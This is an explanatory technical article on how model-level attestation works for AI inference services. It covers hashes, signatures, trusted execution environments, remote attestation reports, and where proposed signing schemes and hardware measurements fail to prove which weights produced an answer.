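# Model-level attestation for AI systems and its dependence on confidential computing hardware

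## What model attestation claims and what it is built from

Model-level attestation is evidence, which an outsider can check, that an AI model with identified weights produced a given output. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they distinguish it from other models of the same design. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Few users have a copy of the weights, and most reach a model through a provider's application programming interface (API). A program sends a request to the API and receives text along with a field giving the model's name.

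The provider writes the model name field, and nothing in the response text proves it is accurate. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what might be running instead: a smaller model at busy hours, the advertised model with its numbers rounded to fewer bits, a model with some layers skipped or the conversation cut short, or a stored answer to a similar question. Each of these saves the provider money, and the text alone will not reveal it if it affects only a small share of requests. Customers who buy through a reseller are worse off, because the reseller can rewrite the name field too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found substitution widespread among the services it covered.

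The large providers mostly offer no proof of this kind. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance tools that work while a model is in use, reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets API customers request inference (the running of a trained model) inside attested hardware, and that OpenAI and Anthropic document no such option. The survey still rates the technique as near-term. The hardware is already on sale, and the remaining work is to connect it to the AI services customers use.

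### Who wants the proof

Paying customers have the plainest reason to want model attestation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry that a host will swap an expensive model for a cheaper, weaker one.

A safety test scores one particular set of weights, so the score is of little use to the public if the company then serves a different set. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which protected hardware runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the result to a fingerprint of the model. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint.

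Model owners also have something to verify when their weights run on somebody else's machines. The party that runs and physically holds those machines is the operator, which may or may not also be the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, says the owner needs to confirm that the program about to receive the weights is the one the owner authorised, and that it will not copy them elsewhere. This check concerns the machine and happens before any output exists, but it uses the same mechanisms, so the two subjects often appear together.

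### Four claims in one sentence

"This model produced this output" sounds like a single claim. It contains four, and any one of them can be false while the other three hold:

- The file claim: these weights are the named model.
- The loading claim: the machine that answered had loaded these weights.
- The computation claim: the loaded weights computed this output from this input.
- The delivery claim: the output reached the user unchanged.

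The file claim fails when a file is not the model named on its label. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes models on public download sites such as Hugging Face that contain backdoors, meaning bad behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Suppose one of these files is a doctored copy published under the name of a respectable model. A company that downloads it in good faith could load and run it correctly and deliver the answers intact, but still be wrong about which model it is running.

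Compression makes this claim less clear than it looks, because rounding the weights to fewer bits produces a different file that a provider may still sell under the old name. *Attestable Audits* does the rounding inside the protected hardware and publishes a signed record linking the fingerprints of the original and rounded versions.

The loading claim fails when the right model file exists and matches its published fingerprint, but the machine answering requests runs something else. For example, a provider might keep the genuine model on disk but send some traffic to a smaller one at peak times. The provider need not be responsible. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that several models often share a server, with a routing step choosing among them for each request, and that attackers can manipulate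 this choice without altering any model or code.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that, from 5 August 2025, some requests to its Sonnet 4 model were mistakenly sent to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic describes the difference as one of server configuration, so the incident resembles a loading failure but probably wasn't one. It still gives a fair idea of how a loading failure would look from outside. Some users got worse answers, others noticed nothing, and the reports contradicted each other.

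The same postmortem describes a clear failure of the computation claim. On 25 August, a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers caused an error in token generation, the step where the system picks the next word or word fragment. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a person who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the servers had the wrong weights or had failed to load them, but the output was not what those weights should have produced. Skipped layers and stored answers, from Song's list, are deliberate versions of the same failure.

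The delivery claim can fail after the model has finished. Many programs reach a provider through a router or relay, which decrypts the request, opens a second connection to the provider and passes the answer back. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free routers and found that one paid and eight free ones, about 2% of the sample, inserted malicious code into answers.

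*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later reported milder results. It confirmed no insertions in 3,332 screened responses from 20 relays, though four relays returned tool calls (instructions for the client's software to carry out) that the request had expressly switched off. The two results are compatible because the later test used plain standalone requests, which an attacker waiting for a more valuable target would have let pass. Most importantly for this section, Wu and colleagues also point out that checking the computation does not protect the answer on its way to the user.

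A middleman can also edit the question, in which case the right model produces the answer, but to a question the user didn't send. Useful evidence must therefore identify both the input and the output, so the user can compare the input with what they sent.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The fingerprints mentioned so far are hashes. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so 64 characters can identify a terabyte of weights. A model hash is a hash of a model's weight files, used as the model's identifier.

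A digital signature shows who vouches for a hash, which the hash alone cannot show. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature on a message and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. The standard security requirement is that an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one.

A signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed exactly these bytes. If a provider signs the sentence "model X wrote this answer" with its own ordinary key, it cannot later deny having made the claim, but the customer still has only the provider's word that the claim is true. Song dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party that might be cheating.

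A public key is a number, so the checker also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Certificates form chains in which a root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the key in a particular device. The checker stores only the root key, known as a trust anchor, and follows the chain up to it, confirming that no issuer has withdrawn a certificate.

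### Why hardware comes into it

In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Mike Bursell, executive director of an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, uses an example to explain why special hardware is needed. Bursell imagines asking an acquaintance to run a program in a protected environment because the acquaintance is not trustworthy. The acquaintance reports that it is done, but the report is worthless because it comes from the person the arrangement was meant to guard against. A signature from a key the acquaintance cannot use would help.

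A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's administrator. The chip encrypts the protected memory so even the operating system cannot read it, and disables debugging tools that would let someone watch or alter the program. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Confidential computing means processing data inside a hardware TEE that can attest to its own state.

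That last ability starts from a hardware root of trust, a secret key and some fixed logic that the manufacturer builds into the chip. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, uses "root of trust" for a component that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about it exists. Each layer of software can be checked by a lower layer, but there is no layer below the root of trust to check it, so trust in it rests on the manufacturer's assurance.

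The checking consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of software or data, recorded so that any change is noticeable. Measuring usually happens in stages. In the RFC's example, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the small program that starts the computer) before letting it run, and the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, which can then hash an application. What gets measured differs between processors and GPUs.

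A measurement is meaningless until the checker compares it with a reference value, the known-good measurement, which normally comes from the software's publisher. Anyone who doesn't want to rely on the publisher's word can build the software from its public source code and check that the hash matches. This works only if the build is reproducible, and a matching hash is reassuring only if somebody has audited the source. Xie and colleagues made the trusted part of their attested router reproducible. They also kept it small, at 851 lines, because the guarantee depends on that code being correct.

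An attestation report, or quote, is a set of measurements signed with a key that traces back to the chip maker. It also has a small field that software inside the TEE can fill with arbitrary bytes.

### One exchange, from challenge to decision

RFC 9334 names the parties in remote attestation, the procedure by which one computer checks whether a remote one can be trusted. Suppose a clinic wants to send patient notes to a model on a cloud company's server. The server is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. The clinic is the relying party, which must decide whether to send the notes. A verifier, which the clinic trusts, judges the evidence. The chip maker is the endorser, which vouches in a certificate that the chip protects its signing key and measures accurately. A reference value provider, here the publisher of the server's software, supplies known-good hashes for comparison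 with the evidence.

The exchange then runs like this:

1. The clinic asks the verifier for a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted, and passes it to the server as a challenge.
2. The protected hardware on the server gathers its measurements, places the nonce beside them and signs the whole. This report is the evidence.
3. The server sends the evidence to the clinic, which forwards it to the verifier unread.
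4. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the chip maker's root key, checks that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier sends the clinic a verdict, the attestation result. The clinic applies its own policy to that and either sends the notes or breaks off.

The server can instead fetch the verdict itself and show it to many customers, as a traveller shows a passport. Or the clinic can run the verifier on its own computer, which merges the two roles.

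The nonce prevents replays. Without it, an operator could save one good report, change the software, and keep presenting the old report forever. The clinic can use the nonce to confirm that the hardware signed the report after the challenge went out, but it learns nothing else about timing. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values inside a report may be much older than the signature on it. This is normal for AI models, because hashing a huge weight file for every request would be slow. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for instance, hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result for every later answer.

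An operator could also forward the challenge to a machine that would pass attestation while serving the clinic from one that would not. The free field in the report prevents this. The software inside the TEE generates the key for its encrypted connection and puts that key, or a hash of it, in the field, which ties the report to the connection the clinic is using.

If every check passes, the clinic has evidence that the remote system was launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) puts it. That evidence covers only the system's state at launch.

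### From the machine to the model

That exchange is platform attestation, which covers only a machine and the software it started with. The clinic has learned that a certain serving program is running on a genuine chip, but not which weights the program later read from disk or whether a particular paragraph came from them. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that frameworks such as RATS establish a platform's identity and the integrity of its code but produce no evidence about individual answers.

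Model-level attestation adds that evidence, and on trusted hardware the usual method is to have the measured program do some more hashing. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running AI models under regulatory supervision, writes the result out compactly. For weights *w*, input *x* and output *y*, the system records

Sign(H(*w*, *x*, *y*), *G*)

where H is a hash, *G* is an attestation from the GPU that did the arithmetic, and the signature comes from the TEE. The accompanying statement is that *y* came from the model with hash H(*w*), on input *x*, inside a named TEE paired with that GPU. A signed record of this kind, tying one request and one response to a model hash, is an inference receipt.

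Of the four claims, such a receipt most directly supports those about loading and computation. It also helps support the delivery claim if the user hashes the text they received and compares the result with the hash in the receipt. The file claim remains unverified until someone trustworthy publishes the named model's expected hash.

The receipt also depends on the layers beneath it. The signature covers whatever hash the program supplied, so the receipt is only as trustworthy as the program. The checker identifies the program from the platform's measurements, and trusts those measurements because of a key inside a chip. Anyone who obtained that key could sign a receipt for an answer no model wrote. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore include among the things a service provider must guarantee that the root of trust's private key has not leaked.

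Attestation can fail even when the key is safe. Chantasantitam and colleagues object that existing systems of this kind record how the TEE was set up but not what happens inside it later. Common machine-learning libraries have exploitable flaws, and an attacker who gets in through one could replace the weights after the program has hashed them. The receipt would then attach the original model's hash to an answer computed with the replacement weights, so the computation claim would be false even though the loading claim was true at start-up.

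EVOLVE addresses this by routing the program's memory writes through a small monitor, except for writes to its temporary working area. The monitor keeps a flag that stays at 1 as long as only the requested operation has written to the output, and drops to 0 at any violation. The signed report includes this flag. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Both are tiny compared with a language model, so it is hard to estimate the slowdown for a language model from these figures.

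Hardware attestation also has limited coverage. Song argues that TEE attestation ties a provider to particular confidential-computing GPUs and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves its Claude models on all three kinds of hardware, so if Song is right, a scheme built on GPU attestation would cover only some of Claude's answers. The alternatives are a mathematical proof of the computation, which has required a lot of computation to produce, and recomputing the answer elsewhere, which requires the checker to have the model's weights, and customers of a closed model do not have them.

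Neither platform attestation nor model-level attestation shows whether a model is safe or its answers are accurate. The term can be confusing because it also has a broader, ordinary meaning. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short security guide, uses it for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness. In the narrower technical sense, as Xie and colleagues put it, attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". A model with a backdoor can be hashed like any other, and a server that runs it faithfully will produce valid receipts even for harmful answers.

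## Signatures alone: a proposed chain from training data to output

A provider can give customers some evidence about a model without special chips by signing statements about it with ordinary keys. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending this to a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer.

The document is an Internet-Draft dated 31 March 2026. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one has no standing as a standard, though its first page carries the IETF's name and gives the intended status as "Standards Track". Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, list it as an individual submission outside any IETF stream and cite a version 01 dated 26 August 2026. The March text, version 00, expired on 2 October.

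### Five records and three tiers of keys

In the March version, each record has a timestamp, a signature and a reference to the previous record. The reference is usually a hash, so changing a record breaks the link from the next one.

The chain starts with the training data. The provider hashes every document and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. It then signs the root along with statements about the data, for example that all of it was licensed. The provider can later prove that a particular document was in the collection by providing a short list of hashes, without revealing the other documents. This doesn't prove that the model was trained on that collection, so a verifier has to trust the provider on that point.

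The weights record contains a SHA-256 hash of all the weights in a fixed order. For models too large to hash in one go, Sharif uses another Merkle tree, with one hash per layer at the bottom. The draft's example model has 96 layers, so proving that a given layer belongs to it takes at most seven other hashes. Hashing models this large takes substantial computation. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte and must be measured and signed again after every modification, and proposes moving the work to GPUs.

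An optional quantization record covers a model whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits. It contains the hashes of the original and rounded models, the name and hash of the rounding tool, and two error figures for each layer. Checkers should reject a model if these errors are too large.

The deployment record links a model to a server. It contains the hash of the deployed weights and a public key. The server signs its answers with the matching private key.

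Finally, the server creates a record for each output. It hashes the answer and the prompt, adds the model's name, the weight hash, the time, a nonce and a running number, and signs all of it. The signature is sent in HTTP headers, the labelled lines that accompany a web response. When an answer is streamed, the signature comes at the end, so a program that acts on text as it arrives may do so before it can check the signature. Sharif also allows servers to sign individual chunks, but doesn't require it.

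The keys come in three tiers. The provider's root key lasts for years and stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. The root key signs the model signing keys, one per model family, which last for months and sign the weights and deployment records. Each deployment also has its own inference key, which lasts days to weeks and signs answers. Separating the keys limits the damage from theft. A thief with an inference key can forge answers from one deployment until the provider withdraws the key, but anyone who controls the root key can forge the whole chain. All of these keys belong to the provider, however, and an HSM signs whatever its owner submits.

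### A dishonest provider passes every check

Sharif's list of threats includes "silent substitution" of a weaker model by the provider, but the draft's own checks do not catch it.

Suppose a provider has a large model A and a much cheaper model B. It prepares the training data and weights records for A honestly, and the hash of A's weights is *a*. It then signs a deployment record containing *a* and a public key *K*, loads B onto the server, and configures the server to write *a* into every response. A customer sends a prompt and B answers it. The customer follows Sharif's eight steps for verifying an output:

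1. Read the key's ID from the response. The ID is that of *K*.
2. Download the provider's list of public keys. The provider's own website supplies it.
3. Find *K* in the list. It is there because the provider put it there.
4. Rebuild the signed data from the response and its headers. The customer hashes the prompt and B's answer, and copies *a* from a header.
5. Check the signature. It is valid, since the server signed exactly this data.
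6. Check that the timestamp is recent, ideally within 300 seconds. It is.
7. Check that the nonce is new. It is, because the server has just made it up.
8. Optionally, compare the weight hash with known-good versions. It matches, because *a* really is the hash of A.

(Step 4 would be awkward in practice. The signed data includes a model version and a deployment ID, but the headers do not, so the customer's software would have to find them elsewhere.)

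A longer procedure, meant for auditors, also fails. The auditor fetches the deployment record, which has a valid signature and contains the hash *a*, matching the hash in the response. The weights record and the training data record also have valid signatures, and everything in them is true. The signatures therefore form an unbroken chain from A's training data to an answer that A didn't produce.

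Here the file and delivery claims are true, but the loading and computation claims are false. No step compares *a* with the weights in use. Someone who downloads a model can hash the file, but an API customer has no file, so for them the weight hash is only text the server sent. The provider can commit this fraud by changing one line of configuration. The same mismatch could happen by accident if the server copied the hash from a settings file and someone loaded the wrong model.

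In *AFiR SPICE Profile*, another Internet-Draft that relies on signatures alone, Rotzin (2026) is more careful about what a signature proves. According to the draft, it proves only that a certain agent, at a certain time, signed a commitment to an input hash, an output hash and a model name. Signing takes 0.785 milliseconds and requires no special hardware or changes to the software that runs the model. However, because the scheme leaves that software unchanged, it cannot observe which weights the software loaded.

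### The hardware quote

Sharif's deployment record has a field for better evidence, which holds the name of a hardware platform (in the example, an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode) and an attestation quote from it. However, neither verification procedure includes checking the quote. The provider's signature covers the field, so an outsider can't change its contents unnoticed, but the provider could fill it with an old quote, a quote from another machine or random characters, and the record would still pass.

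Examining the quote would let the checker verify a signature that the provider cannot make. The checker would run the same checks on the quote as the clinic's verifier, using reference values for a known serving program, and confirm that the quote's free field contains *K* or its hash. They would also need to confirm that the answer was signed with *K*, another comparison missing from both procedures.

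Even then, the quote would stop the fraud only if the serving program generated *K* inside the TEE, so that the provider never held the private half, and hashed the weights it loaded rather than copying a hash from a settings file. Sharif doesn't specify either requirement. A provider who ran this program with B would produce receipts containing B's hash, which wouldn't match A's. If the provider altered the program to write *a* anyway, the program's measurement would no longer match the reference value. Tsyrulnikov takes this approach, with receipts signed inside a TEE and a verifier who must appraise the platform's attestation. The customer then relies on the chip maker and the program's auditors instead of the provider.

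### What the signatures do achieve

Signing works much better against everyone other than the provider, so it would greatly help people who buy through resellers. Some of the routers that Liu, Shou and colleagues tested inserted malicious code into answers. Under Sharif's scheme, a router that edited an answer would change its hash and could not produce the provider's signature for the new one. A reseller that passed off another company's model could not produce the right signature either. If it substituted a cheaper model from the same provider, the signed record would name the cheaper model, as long as the provider was honest. Edits to the prompt would also be detectable if the record included the prompt's hash.

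The customer needs to get the public keys directly from the provider and treat a missing signature as a failure, since a router could otherwise delete the headers.

A provider also cannot easily deny what it has signed, and the dishonest provider above has signed a false statement for every answer B gave. If a former employee leaked the server's configuration, the receipts would show what the provider had told each customer. Signing therefore leaves evidence that could harm the provider if something else exposes the fraud, although it doesn't detect the substitution itself.

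This evidence can weaken with time. In *AI Attestation Receipts*, a draft for a similar signed record, Chueayen (2026) points out that if a key is stolen, even receipts dated before the theft become doubtful, because the thief can backdate new ones. A provider could exploit this by claiming that a thief had signed an embarrassing answer. Chueayen suggests an append-only log or outside witnesses to address this. Under Sharif's rules, the provider also removes an old key from its public list after a recommended 30 days and keeps it in its own archive. A customer who expects a dispute should therefore save the deployment record, which contains the key, along with the receipt.

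### Signing the files

One part of Sharif's chain, signing weight files, is already in use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for it called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model's package, including weights and configuration files, and signs the whole list once. The signature is in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. Anyone who downloads the package can hash the files again and confirm that they came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered them since.

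OMS accepts several kinds of keys, and one option is Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure. The signer proves their identity with a login token, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that identity which lasts just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature then go into a public log, which Sharif's March draft does not have. The log makes it hard for a rogue insider to release a model in the company's name unnoticed, and it lets people verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

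Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access, which defeats the purpose of short-lived certificates.

Sharif correctly objects that Sigstore signs files at rest and does not cover outputs. OMS has the same limit, so a valid signature on A's files does not help an API customer whose requests go to B. But file signing provides stronger evidence about the files than Sharif's output record provides about outputs, because the person checking has the files and can compute the hashes independently.

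Publishers have started to use OMS. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the software in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has integrated OMS. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, labels the software alpha.

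Verification of model signatures lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcement of signature checks is still manual on the servers that download and run models, although Red Hat ships a tool that verifies a model's signature before the server starts. Many models also have no signature to check. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), many public repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from.

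Publishers who sign their models often leave parts of the package unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's prompt. The attack works if the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole package and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

### Rounded copies

The file people run also often differs from the one that was signed. People who run models on their own computers mostly use versions with the weights rounded to about 4 bits, often made by a third party. That third party can sign the rounded file, but as Liu and Tsai point out, the signature shows only who made it. Someone who added a backdoor during the rounding could also produce a valid signature for the result.

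A verifier can check the rounding by repeating it and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for rounded models. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the process under known conditions. Most of these files could probably still be reproduced if the missing details were supplied. For four repositories that disclosed more than usual, the published information alone was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After the researchers supplied a compiler setting and the exact precision for each part of the model, seven of eight files (4-bit and 8-bit) matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. The compiler setting matters because some builds combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds slightly differently. Turning this off made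 the tested machines agree in most cases and had no detectable effect on quality in the one model measured.

Sharif's quantization record would not close this gap. According to Liu and Tsai, it identifies the rounding tool by hash but doesn't require the calibration data used in rounding or a description from which others could recreate the build. Its limits on error per layer are also weaker than they look. Liu and Tsai made tiny edits to one word's entry in a model, and its completion of "the opposite of hot is" became "hot". Every edit stayed below their own detection threshold, and they consider Sharif's limits a check of the same kind. The attack failed on one of three prompts.

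The draft also lists a threat in which an attacker prepares a full-precision model that behaves well until somebody rounds its weights. No check on the rounding can catch this, because the rounding is done correctly and a quantization record would describe it accurately.

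## What the processor and GPU report about themselves

A provider's own signature cannot show which weights a server loaded. A signature from a key inside a chip is harder for the provider to misuse, but its value depends on what the hardware measured before signing.

On a server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs from the Blackwell generation, for example, the software that serves the model can run in a confidential virtual machine (VM), which Intel's TDX isolates from the server's administrator. NVIDIA's confidential mode, which first appeared in the earlier Hopper generation, extends the protected area to the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mode needs a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor, because the VM holds the sensitive data before the GPU gets it and has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker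 who takes over the VM therefore defeats the GPU's protection as well.

### From power-on to the first request

When the server powers on, a security processor in each GPU starts from code that nobody can change and checks the signature on its firmware (the low-level software that runs a device). Each GPU has a secret identity key that NVIDIA burned into it during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports.

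The operator then launches the VM. Intel's TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode, hashes the VM's firmware and stores the result in a register named MRTD. That value stays fixed for as long as the VM exists. Once the VM is running, its early software hashes the later stages into four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3.

Next, NVIDIA's driver inside the VM establishes encryption keys with the GPU. The link between them passes through hardware that the operator controls, so they encrypt most of what they send over it. The VM sends each GPU a nonce and gets back a signed report. For the processor's half of the evidence, the VM requests a report on its registers from the TDX module. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how an Intel program in a separate SGX enclave then confirms that the report comes from the same machine and signs it, producing a quote. The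 certificate for the signing key leads back to Intel.

In the reference design from NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, an agent in the VM sends the evidence to an outside key server, which releases the model's decryption key if the evidence passes. The VM can then decrypt the weights, copy them to the GPUs and accept its first request, all after the hardware has made its measurements.

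### What the reports cover

The table below lists what each report covers by default. The entries for Intel's registers follow Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, and other systems may divide the boot stages differently.

| Report | Part | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX quote | MRTD | The VM's firmware |
| | RTMR0 | Firmware settings, including those for secure boot |
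| | RTMR1 | The boot loader |
| | RTMR2 | The operating system's kernel (its core) and start-up options |
| | RTMR3 | Nothing, until software writes to it |
| | Other fields | Hash and version of the TDX module, debug setting, 64 free bytes |
| AMD SEV-SNP report | Launch digest | The VM's firmware and the initial state of its virtual processors |
| | Other fields | Privilege level of the software that requested the report, 64 free bytes |
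| NVIDIA GPU report | Measurements | 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration |
| | Other fields | Driver and firmware versions, nonce |

By default, AMD's launch digest covers less than the others. *SNPGuard* (2024) extends it to the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up options by inserting their hashes into the VM's firmware before AMD's hardware measures the firmware.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 results that the company's verifier can return for each GPU. They include the hardware model, a device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. The list has no separate entry for confidential mode. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) states that the GPU's attestation confirms the mode, so the setting is presumably part of the measured configuration.

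Neither the processor's report nor the GPU's includes the model's weights. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a server with TDX and Blackwell GPUs. MRTD and the first three runtime registers have values, RTMR3 is all zeros, and no field identifies a model. The dishonest provider from the previous section, who advertised the large model A and served the cheap model B, would get the same result with either model. The exception is a deployment that builds the weights into the measured boot image, or stores them on a disk whose hash is included in that image.

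### Writing a model hash into the processor's report

RTMR3 is free for software to use. According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), all four runtime registers are append-only. Software in the VM submits a measurement *m*, and the new value of the register is a hash of the old value followed by *m*:

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old ‖ *m*)

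SHA-384 is a hash function like SHA-256 with a longer output (48 bytes), and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

Suppose the serving program hashes model A while loading it and gets *a*. RTMR3 starts at zero, so after the program submits *a*, the register contains R₁ = SHA-384(0 ‖ *a*). A customer who knows *a* can do the same calculation and compare the result with the quote. If the program later loads B and submits *b*, the register changes to R₂ = SHA-384(R₁ ‖ *b*). Nobody knows a practical way to find another entry that would return the register to R₁, so the entry for B stays until the VM restarts. When there are many entries, the server sends a log of them with the quote. The customer repeats the calculation for each entry in order, and a missing or altered entry gives a final value that doesn't match the quote.

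The rule protects the list of entries but doesn't ensure that they are true, because the processor hashes whatever bytes it receives. A program that loads B can submit *a*. The register will then contain R₁, and the quote that includes it will have a valid Intel signature. The provider in the previous section made the same false claim with its own keys.

MRTD and the first three runtime registers identify the software that could have written a false entry to RTMR3. If their values match audited software, and that software lets only a program that records entries accurately write to RTMR3, the customer has good reason to believe the entry. Checking RTMR3 alone doesn't provide that assurance, because any software with access to the register can produce the expected value.

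The serving program usually loads after the kernel, so the boot registers may not cover it. This leaves a gap between the kernel and the weights unless something else measures the program before it runs. Developers on the Linux kernel mailing list (2024) discussed two ways to do this. A trusted agent in the VM can hash each application package and extend a register with the result, or the kernel can do the hashing itself, so that only the kernel has to be trusted. Phala Network, which hosts models on this kind of hardware, has its software verify the model's checksum after downloading it, so its documentation says the software must be open source and reproducible.

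Linux support for these registers is recent. Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, proposed kernel changes to give software access to them, and another developer warned that without the changes nobody could use the registers to measure a workload. The Linux kernel (2025) documentation lists the registers from version 6.16 onwards.

AMD's launch digest is fixed once the VM starts, so later entries usually go in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many computers use to record how they booted. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) runs the virtual TPM at the VM's most privileged level, where the launch digest covers it, and puts a hash of its key in the free field of AMD's report. The verifier uses AMD's signature to check the virtual TPM, then relies on the virtual TPM for everything recorded later. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that each version of the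 added software changes the launch digest, so verifiers must keep track of the versions they accept.

### Joining the two reports

An operator could, in principle, combine a genuine quote from one server with a genuine GPU report from another. The customer therefore needs evidence that the VM described in the quote is using the GPUs described in the report.

Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, handles both reports in one procedure. Client software collects the quote from the VM and the evidence from the GPU driver, then sends both to Intel. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed result. Intel includes that result in its own and signs the combined result. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

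The link between the GPUs and the VM depends mostly on the measured software in the VM, which requests the GPU reports and sets up the encrypted sessions. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, 2026) proposes a common format for joint results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The format has a field for whether all the parts are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so a customer who cares about the binding should insist that it be included.

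Customers can run much of the checking themselves, but they still have to rely on NVIDIA. Trustee is an open-source verifier that customers can run on a trusted machine, but NVIDIA's instructions configure it to send GPU evidence to NRAS. Intel also offers a local NVIDIA verifier, which compares the evidence with reference values without calling NRAS, but it gets those values and the certificate status from NVIDIA.

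In RFC 9334's terms, NVIDIA is the GPU's endorser, its reference value provider and, usually, its verifier. Having one company in all three roles would matter less if outsiders could rebuild the GPU's firmware from source and compare hashes, but Gu and colleagues report that most of the relevant code is closed.

A genuine signature also doesn't show that a machine is fit to use. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that Intel provides the means to verify that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform, but expects customers to check the contents against their own policy. Intel's sample result is a properly signed token, but it gives the processor's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. A customer who checked only the signature would accept it.

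### What happens after the check

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. For the same reason, the result gives little assurance about an answer the server produces three weeks later. Intel's sample token is valid for five minutes, but the server can keep running long after that without another check. Kostal and colleagues state that a joint result reflects the system's state only at the time the evidence was collected. Their design assumes that the hardware never changes afterwards, and the operator's systems must prevent anyone from plugging in another GPU.

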